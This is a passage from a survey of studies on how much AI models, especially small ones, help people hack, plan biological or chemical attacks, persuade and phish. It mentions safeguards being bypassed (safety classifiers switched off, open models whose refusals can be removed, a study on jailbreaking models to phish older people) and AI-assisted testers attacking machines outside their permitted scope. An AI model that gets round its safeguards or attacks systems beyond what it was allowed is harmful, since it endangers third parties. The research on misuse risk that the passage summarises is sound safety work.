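Larger models are not much better than small ones at identifying flawed code when they see only one function. In *DefenderBench* (2025), Zhang, Côté and colleagues had models sort two sets of code samples into flawed and harmless. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.6 and 48.6 out of 100, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 50.6 and 51.4, all close to what guessing would score. No model scored above 60 on either set, including the best closed models of the time. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) tested four open models of up to 32 billion parameters on pairs of flawed and repaired functions, and none judged more than 6% of the pairs correctly. One likely reason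 is that a function's safety can depend on code elsewhere in the program that the model never sees.

### Searching whole codebases

Fort's broader claim is that a model matters less than the system around it, meaning the software and expertise that choose which code to read, supply the context and check the findings. AISLE's business is built on such a system, so it benefits if people accept this claim. Fort disclosed the connection in a reply to critics, and went further by writing that much cheaper models, if specially trained and well supported, are about as good as Mythos at finding new flaws.

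AISLE then built a simple scanner to test the idea. In *System Over Model*, Fort explains that the scanner has a model summarise each file, look for flaws and review its own findings several times. Given the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-20b now found it in two of three runs. It also raised no false alarms on the repaired version in three runs, whereas without the extra review it had raised them in all three. This is good evidence that the system helps, but it comes from a few runs on one flaw, with instructions that AISLE had tuned for flaws of that general type. Fort reports no such test on the harder OpenBSD flaw.

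AISLE also ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. This scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a closed OpenAI model of undisclosed size, so it does not show what a small open model can do. Hundreds of possible flaws survived the automatic review. The company examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants, and found that "a number" were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the project's security team was investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. All of the company's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in fees.

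De Wachter and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model in a system that searched more than 4,000 open-source projects on three desktop-class machines. The search led to 187 confirmed flaws, 160 of them of high or critical severity. Software without a language model first picked out suspicious places in the code, such as those near an earlier repair that might have been incomplete. The small model then ranked these candidates, and stronger AI agents and human reviewers checked them.

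It is hard to say how much the small model contributed. In a test on 75 publicly known flaws, its ranking put the right function among the top 25 candidates in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as a random order would have. It seemed to do far better on the queues from the search, where its top ten contained 7.5 times as many confirmed flaws as a random order would have. But reviewers had read those queues in the model's order, and the comparison included only queues known to contain a real flaw, so De Wachter and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit. The small model saved reviewers some time, while other parts of the system were used to select where to search and to confirm which flaws were real.

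Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of Claude Mythos's bug reports and judged 90.8% of them to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Another 21,119 had no outside review. AISLE gives no comparable percentage for its own scan, so the two can't be compared on the share of reports that are real, which matters most to the people who have to read them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) studied 24 projects and found that large models still raise false alarms when they search whole projects.

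Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, gives Fort some support. It found that an open model beat Mythos at detecting one class of website flaw, both in the share of flaws found and in the share of reports that were correct. It also found a large gap between models on their own and models inside specialised systems. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method, had it look for many kinds of flaw at once, and sells one of the specialised systems.

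### Capture-the-flag exercises

AISLE's tests did not include gaining access to a computer, which takes more than finding a flaw. Fort asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's protections were missing, but nobody ran any of the models' proposals. gpt-oss-20b gave a reasonable outline that included some functions that do not exist.

Capture-the-flag exercises test more of the process. The solver has to break into a program, decode a message or take software apart to recover the "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves success. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two families of Alibaba's open models on three collections of these puzzles, at school, university and professional level. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, with up to 40 turns at a command line. The researchers then trained the models further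 on simulated solutions to other puzzles and tested them again. The table gives the percentage solved before and after that training.

| Model | School level (91 puzzles) | University level (192) | Professional level (40) | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1 → 47.3 | 2.0 → 4.2 | 0 → 7.5 | 10.8 → 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.0 → 68.1 | 3.1 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 14.9 → 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.1 → 71.4 | 4.7 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 15.0 | 23.2 → 27.9 |
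| Qwen3 8B | 41.8 → 64.8 | 1.6 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 23.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.4 → 73.6 | 2.6 → 9.9 | 12.5 → 20.0 | 20.1 → 29.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 → 82.4 | 4.7 → 13.5 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 33.4 |

As released, Qwen3 8B solved 38 of the 91 school puzzles but only 3 of the 192 university ones and 2 of the 40 professional ones. The 32-billion-parameter version did much better on the school puzzles but also solved only 2 of the professional ones. Size made the clearest difference on puzzles easy enough for some of these models to solve. On the professional set, solving one more puzzle raises a model's score by 2.5 percentage points, so the ranking there is mostly noise.

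Special training improved the 8B model about as much as a fourfold increase in size. The trained 8B model solved 23.2% of all the puzzles, slightly more than the untrained 32B model. In OpenAI's worst-case study, by contrast, extra training barely improved gpt-oss-120b, perhaps because small general-purpose models had more room to improve. When both the 8B and 32B models had the special training, the 32B model was again about ten percentage points ahead.

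An even smaller model shows signs of the same effect. De Wachter and colleagues cite a security model of about 4 billion parameters that solved 21.1% of the subtasks in the professional collection, compared with 7.6% for the model its developer started from. Subtasks break a puzzle into guided steps, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

### Operating inside a computer or network

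Attackers who get into one computer often want to reach others. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could do this in simulated networks. Each model could choose among three kinds of action and had up to 100 steps to take over as many computers as possible. Llama 3.1 8B captured 24% of the computers in a network with a regular layout and 17% in an irregular one. Choosing actions at random captured 19% and 22%. The 70-billion-parameter version, released on the same date, captured 78% and 44%.

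That is one of the clearest gaps in any cyber test between a small model and a larger one from the same family, although the simulation leaves out much of the difficulty of running real commands. Scores in the simulation also depend on more than general ability, because o1-preview, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, captured only about 17% of each network.

An 8-billion-parameter model had more trouble running commands on a real system. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026), the model ran locally, without special training, against a practice machine deliberately built with known weaknesses. A separate program ranked the machine's services for the model and blocked some kinds of faulty command. The model gained verified control through some of the services, but it completed only 10.9% of a strict checklist that counted each service separately. It invented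 commands, misread results and often repeated what had already failed.

The checklist may understate how useful the model is to an attacker, who needs only one way in. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) used the same practice machine but counted any verified break-in as success. By that standard, the 8B model succeeded too, although the ranking program helped it and solutions for this machine are public.

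Harder machines require a chain of steps. Lovelace and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, an open model many times larger than a small one, on two of these machines. It completed about half the steps on each and finished neither. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a newer system that worked without human help, completed every step on both. The two setups differed in almost every respect, so the difference between the models may not explain the whole gap. In its failed runs, Kimi often had the information it needed but kept trying variations of an approach that did not work. Small models are likely to have the same difficulty, since a much larger one does.

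The best result for a small model comes from a narrower task. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, tested whether models given an ordinary user account on a Linux computer could gain full control of the computer. Each model tried 12 scenarios ten times each, all based on weaknesses that security courses commonly teach. The table gives success within 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model and the commands it runs.

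| Model | Parameters (billions) | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | at most 30.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not published | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, specially trained | 4 | 93.3% |

Without special training, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, possibly because it was released later. In a separate check, shortening the 4-billion model's instructions cut its success rate from 42% to 22%. After special training, it did better than Gemma 4 31B, which has almost eight times as many parameters. The final training runs cost an estimated $121, and each success then cost about a fifth of a cent in computing, 83 times less than with Claude.

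The trained model was much less reliable on problems unlike those in its training. It succeeded every time on ten scenarios that resembled its training but had new details, and on one very easy scenario that the original model could already solve. On the one type of weakness the researchers deliberately left out of training, it succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all 10 without any special training, and Normann and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broader knowledge. An attacker could train a small model for a known kind of target, but would have less reason to trust it against an unfamiliar one.

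This is also one of the few cyber tests of small models with a human score for comparison. In an earlier study of the same scenarios, a professional with seven years' experience, given internet access and roughly five minutes per scenario, solved about 75%. Traditional automated tools solved 8% to 25%. The trained 4-billion-parameter model solved more than either, though under different limits on time and tools. No beginner attempted the scenarios, with the model or with a search engine.

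## Trials that compare people using AI with people using a search engine

In a human uplift trial, researchers give an AI model to some people and not to others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. This measures uplift more directly than any test of the model alone, because the people without the model provide the baseline. Few such trials exist because they are slow and expensive, and most have tested the best models available at the time.

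Two early trials found that language models gave no significant uplift over the internet alone. In 2024 Meta asked volunteers from its own staff to attempt one hacking challenge with the internet alone and another with the internet and Llama 3 405B. RAND, a non-profit research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some also with a language model dating from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

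### Hacking with and without a model

RAND later ran a larger trial on hacking for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half had no AI tools, and the other half could use leading closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

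Most differences in how many people completed an attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was not significant either. The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started more than with carrying out the attack.

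The trial's main weakness is that hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so the results for those attacks can't show much about what a model adds. Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to two newer Claude models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. People in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers operated the program themselves, so this was not a second uplift trial, but it suggests that the null result was already out of date when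 RAND published it in May 2026.

Access to an open model greatly improved people's results in a trial of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 people with similar experience of such work. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network, and experts awarded points for each weakness they could confirm, based on its severity.

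People with the model scored 66 points on average, compared with 27 for those without it. The person with the model did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). Thirteen of the 20 people with the model got far enough to find weaknesses in the internal part of the network, which outsiders could not reach directly, as did 3 of the 20 without it.

The same software running without a person scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but it never got into the internal network. It kept working on one entry point, where it found many separate weaknesses, while several people who used it directed it to try elsewhere. A person working without AI got the highest score, 158.

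Fifteen of the people with the model attacked machines they had been told to leave alone, compared with two of those without it. A criminal would not care about permission, but software that attacks extra machines may be easier for defenders to notice.

The trial used only one network and one model. It also compared people matched on their experience with penetration testing, so it is weak evidence about what a complete beginner could do.

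### Written tasks in biology

The clearest gains in biology come from written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which SecureBio and the data company Scale AI tested two groups of novices on eight sets of problems. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

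All participants could search the internet, but those working without AI had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. The others could also use several leading closed models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy increased roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, novices scored 10% without the models and 41% with them, while experts with internet access scored 31%.

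One of the eight sets, a long virology task, showed no gain from AI. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper, so nobody had to find it, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they gave small models the right passage to read. The virology result is less reliable because Zhang's team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it suggests that models help people more than a search engine does partly by finding the right source.

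The main weakness is that only ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, so the result depends heavily on how those ten used the models. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found questions from the public tests online.

A separate study in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that AI helped non-experts. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not name the models or say how many people took part, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

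### A trial in a working laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found much less. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

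Over eight weeks, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence but produced only a harmless one. They received no instructions, so they had to work out the methods, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and learn to use the equipment. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

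The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

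Hong and colleagues planned the trial for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. At those lower rates, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures tended to favor the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

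### Plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the only trial here that covered chemical weapons. They asked 527 people to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by a fictional attacker with a fixed budget. Most participants had taken at least one university-level course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it. One group used an unreleased model of undisclosed size, and the comparison group used an ordinary search engine.

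In each field, one group wrote a plan with the model and another wrote one with the search engine. A third group wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as "material" uplift, an improvement on a measure had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring range. It also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

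Only the radiological plans met that standard. In chemistry, people who used the model to revise a plan improved its practical side, such as avoiding detection, but did not measurably improve the science. Experts judged the model's instructions to be at or above expert level in 69% of the chemistry cases. Evidently, people who get expert-level instructions from a model do not always produce measurably better plans than people who use a search engine.

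Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. The revision test also had no group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day. Requiring both kinds of uplift guards against that, but the trial could then miss a real gain that appeared in only one of them.

Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filter, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Users of an open model could get around both safeguards.

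Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that once caused a pandemic. Ten used the open model Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model. Neither group could use anything else, and the trial had no group without AI. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

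The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, and one person scored about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't quite support that because nobody attempted the task with a search engine. The trial was designed to test marginal risk, and it is weak evidence that Beam adds little to what people can already do with Kimi K3.

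### Why written tasks and laboratory work gave different answers

When people score higher on a written test with AI, the gain partly measures the model's own knowledge, because the model can answer the questions itself. Novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues could copy a model's answers, and on most of the tests the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using models. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%.

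Even with AI's help, a person in a laboratory needs the technique to keep cells free of contamination and a trained eye to judge whether they are healthy. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it let them watch someone do the work. People with AI also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them.

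Novices have trouble asking the right questions, too. Experts write most of the questions used to test models, and they use the correct technical terms and include the relevant details. A beginner has to work out what has gone wrong before asking about it, and may not notice a bad answer. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to order the right things.

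The number of steps also matters, because one persistent error can undo small gains at the other stages. In the laboratory, the models helped people get further but did not help more of them finish. RAND's hacking trial showed a similar pattern, with the largest gains at the start.

This also helps explain why some of the written trials found so little. Gupta and colleagues and Reflection asked for complete plans, while Zhang and colleagues mostly asked separate questions. Participants in the penetration testing trial also earned points for each weakness separately. They had software that carried out the work and could immediately detect whether an attack had succeeded, which no chatbot can do for someone at a laboratory bench.

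Some laboratory evidence suggests that models do help. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that people who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates or comparison group for those studies, and the heaviest users may have been the most determined. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

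### The size of the models

None of these trials is known to have used a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The open models were all far larger, and the developers of the closed models don't publish how large they are.

| Trial | Comparison | Models | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2024) | Internet alone | Llama 3 405B | 405 billion |
| Aguirre and colleagues | No AI tools | Leading closed models | Not published |
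| Yu and colleagues | No language models | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | More than 552 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet without AI | Mainly leading closed models | Not published |
| UK AISI | Internet alone | Leading models, not named | Not given |
| Hong and colleagues | Internet without AI | Leading closed models | Not published |
| Gupta and colleagues | Search engine | An unreleased model | Not published |
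| Reflection | Another open model | Beam and Kimi K3 | 501 billion (Beam) |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success in the penetration testing trial is evidence about large open models. The model could easily be mistaken for a small one because, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running it, it uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. But it stores 552 billion parameters in its main part and another 196 billion in a separate memory, far more than a laptop can hold.

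Without trials of small models, people have to reason from trials of large ones. They tend to do this in one of two ways, depending on whether the trial found uplift.

### From a strong model that did not help to a weaker one

For the laboratory trial, it is reasonable to infer that if the best models of 2025 didn't help people, the small models of 2025 didn't either. Qwen3 8B scored well below o4-mini on every biology and chemistry test that Shanghai AI Lab reported for both, and it is hard to see why a beginner would do better with the weaker model.

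However, a null result only puts an upper limit on how much AI could have helped, and here the limit is high. The confidence interval in the laboratory trial extends to 2.62 times the completion rate with the internet alone, or about 17% instead of 6.6%. A small model could have provided substantial uplift without contradicting that result. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

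The inference can also fail because the stronger model refuses some requests. Refusals slowed many participants in RAND's hacking trial. Someone using a small open model with its refusals removed would not have that problem, and might get more help from it than from a stronger model that refuses some requests. This matters less for the laboratory trial, in which the safety classifiers were off.

A small model, like the one Normann and colleagues trained to take control of Linux computers, may also be better than a larger one at a single task. So a trial that finds no uplift from a general model does not rule out uplift from a small model trained for the task.

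The software around the model also matters. RAND's participants used models as chatbots, so they had to understand each suggestion and carry it out themselves. A weaker model that runs commands and reads the results could save a beginner more work than a stronger one that only gives advice. RAND's retest changed both the models and the software, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

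A trial of the best models of 2025 also can't support this argument for a small model released in 2027, which may be better than any of them.

### From a strong model that helped to a future small one

Small models keep improving. Once one matches the test scores of o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could well help novices as much as those models did in 2025, at least on written questions, because a novice can copy its correct answers.

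This is less certain for harder tasks, because test scores are a poor guide to how much a model helps people. Beam scored 61% on a later version of the human pathogen test that Zhang and colleagues used, where experts score about 31%, and 52% on a virology test where experts score 21%. Yet nine of the ten novices who used Beam to write a full plan scored zero. A small model that matched Beam's test scores might help just as little with that task.

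Models with equal test scores can also differ in how well they work in practice. Most tests use one clear question at a time, while participants in these trials had conversations lasting hours or weeks. In the laboratory trial, 60% of the people with AI uploaded pictures for the models to interpret. People with AI in the Scale AI trial could compare several models and use a tool that searched the web and wrote reports. A small model on a laptop may match a larger one on a test but still lose track of a long conversation, run out of memory or misread a photograph.

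Developers can train a small model on problems very like those in the test, which may raise its score without adding much general ability. The specially trained Linux model, for example, did far worse on the one type of weakness left out of its training. Two models with the same average score may therefore differ greatly in how much they help with an unfamiliar problem.

The novices in the Scale AI trial were overconfident with and without the models. When those using AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. If a small model makes more mistakes than its score suggests when questions are vague or unfamiliar, novices are unlikely to catch them.

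An offender who searches the web today sees AI summaries by default. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries, and Zhang and colleagues had their participants avoid them, because otherwise the group without AI would have been using it. A small model could still provide uplift over a search engine without AI but offer little beyond an ordinary search page.

The inference can also understate the risk. A small open model might help some people more than the chatbots of 2025 did, because it can run in private, without refusals and inside software that automates much of the task. But refusals were not always much of an obstacle. In the Scale AI trial, 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

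Researchers could test both inferences by adding a third group with a small model to a trial that already compares a large model with a search engine. A hacking trial might not need many people, since Yu and colleagues found a clear effect with only 40. A laboratory trial would be much harder, because detecting a doubling of the success rates that Hong and colleagues saw would take nearly 1,000 people across the three groups.

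## Experiments on persuasion and fraud by model size

The trials in hacking and biology compared people with and without AI, but none compared large models with small ones. Researchers who study political persuasion have varied the size of the model and measured how much each one changed people's opinions. Fraud experiments are closer to the harm in question, but most used only leading models, so conclusions about small models and fraud depend partly on whether the political results also apply to fraud.

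### Political messages from 24 models

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write short arguments on ten US political issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Twenty-two were open-weight models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading closed models of the time. The researchers gave all the open-weight models the same basic training in following instructions, so that differences between developers' methods would not distort the comparison.

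In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults rated their agreement with a position on one of the issues, from 0 to 100. Most first read a message of about 200 words written by a model. Some read a message written by a person, and a control group read nothing.

Messages from a model of average size moved opinion 5.8 percentage points towards the position they argued for. The shift grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87). Doubling the number of parameters therefore adds about 0.9 points, whether from 1 billion to 2 billion or from 100 billion to 200 billion, so the gain per added parameter shrinks quickly as models grow.

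The developers of the two closed models have not published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters, which they considered a low estimate. The fitted line then gives a gap between a 7-billion-parameter model and a closed one of

1.26 × ln(300 / 7) ≈ 4.7 points,

which is most of the effect of an average model. But when the researchers compared the models directly, Qwen1.5-7B was not significantly less persuasive than either closed model. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

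These results conflict less than they appear to. Judging by how participants were assigned, only about 350 people read messages from Qwen1.5-7B, compared with about 2,400 for each closed model, so the direct comparison could easily have missed a real gap of two or three points. Qwen1.5-7B was also one of 14 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and it may have stood out partly by luck. The trend line includes some very small models that could barely write, which may make it steeper than it would be among competent models.

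If so, the line should flatten as models get larger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by fitting curves to the data and found no evidence that they fit better than a straight line. They base their argument for a ceiling on a separate analysis, in which they scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on opinion, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Neither did message length or emotional language. The closed models already had perfect scores, so greater size could not raise them.

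On this account, a model is large enough to persuade people once it can reliably write coherent text on the right subject, which is a fairly low threshold. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and larger models may differ from smaller ones in other ways that matter. They advise holding the conclusion "lightly".

Newer models may also have exceeded the ceiling. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models from late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work had found older models about as persuasive as the advertisements. The older models could already write coherently, so something other than coherence must have improved. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference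 between three generations and families of models, but it had only three to five studies of each and could easily have missed a difference.

### Political conversations

A 200-word message gives a larger model little room to use its extra ability, so several of the same researchers next studied conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a written message, and more than a third of the change remained a month later.

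This time the researchers measured scale by training compute. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion (confidence interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the increase was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among models that kept their developers' own training, it was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), so there was no reliable trend. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released months apart, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

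However, the study measures scale by training compute, not by number of parameters. It treats Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B as near equals because they took similar amounts of compute to train, although only Llama 3 8B has fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among uniformly trained models, the effect rises by about 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 3 points would otherwise require about 10^(3/1.83) ≈ 44 times as much compute, or roughly fifty times, given that the inputs are rounded. The uncertainty in the trend allows anything from about 20 to 130 times. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 used roughly fifty times as much compute as the 8B version.

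The small model made this gain with help from a specially trained version of GPT-4o, which had learned from more than 56,000 conversations with real people and helped choose the small model's replies. Training that changed only the small models' own parameters brought no significant improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. That may be true, but those people would also need the conversations and a second model. The experiment does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model running alone on a laptop can match GPT-4o.

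Without this help, the small model still had about two thirds of GPT-4o's effect. That may be enough for someone who wants to influence many people cheaply. For persuasion, the natural comparison is with a human writer, since a search engine cannot argue with anyone. In the 2024 experiment, small models were nearly as persuasive as human writers, so their main advantage is probably the number of messages they can write or conversations they can hold.

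### Phishing emails

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Experiments normally use a harmless link and count how many people click it.

Early models wrote less effective phishing emails than skilled people did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues reported that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails. When people wrote the emails using an expert method, 69% to 79% clicked.

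A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) split 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 54% for emails written by an automated system that had researched each recipient, 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for emails the system wrote with human help, and 12% for a reworded spam email.

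Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The emails also differed in how personal they were. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the system drew on each person's interests and colleagues, and the spam email was hardly personal at all. The difference between 12% and 54% therefore reflects both the model's ability to write an email cheaply and a better-designed, more personal message, which the experts could also produce.

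In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve (11%) clicked on at least one. Emails from Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91 and those from DeepSeek's got none out of 40, but these numbers are too small to rank the models. No comparison group received human-written emails, so the study shows that AI-written emails can work, but not whether they work better than human-written ones. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

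All three experiments relied on leading models that are far too large for a laptop or available only through their developers. A much larger experiment comes closer to the situation of someone with a small model. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. They used only open models running on their own computers, as an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might. The models used public information about each recipient to write a personalized email. On average, 10.0% of recipients clicked on these emails, compared with 3.9% for generic emails and 24.2% for personalized emails written by people.

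The generic emails had about the same click rate whether a person or a model wrote them. The model's advantage was that it could write personal emails cheaply, at about $0.03 each. At these rates, 1,000 automated emails would get 100 clicks for about $30. A person would have to write about 413 emails to get as many clicks, which would take almost 70 hours at ten minutes each. This is volume uplift, since the automated emails were less than half as effective as the handwritten ones.

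The experiment does not show how click rates depend on model size, because Czybik and colleagues used different models for different steps. They chose from families including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, weighing the richer output of larger models against the speed of smaller ones. They also did not try to get the best possible results from any model, so an attacker with the same models might get a click rate above 10%, though one with only a small model might fall below that.

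### A simulated romance scam

Romance scammers may spend weeks building trust before they ask for money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated this trust-building stage. For a week, 22 people texted two partners. They thought both were human, but one was an AI system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten people (about 46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007).

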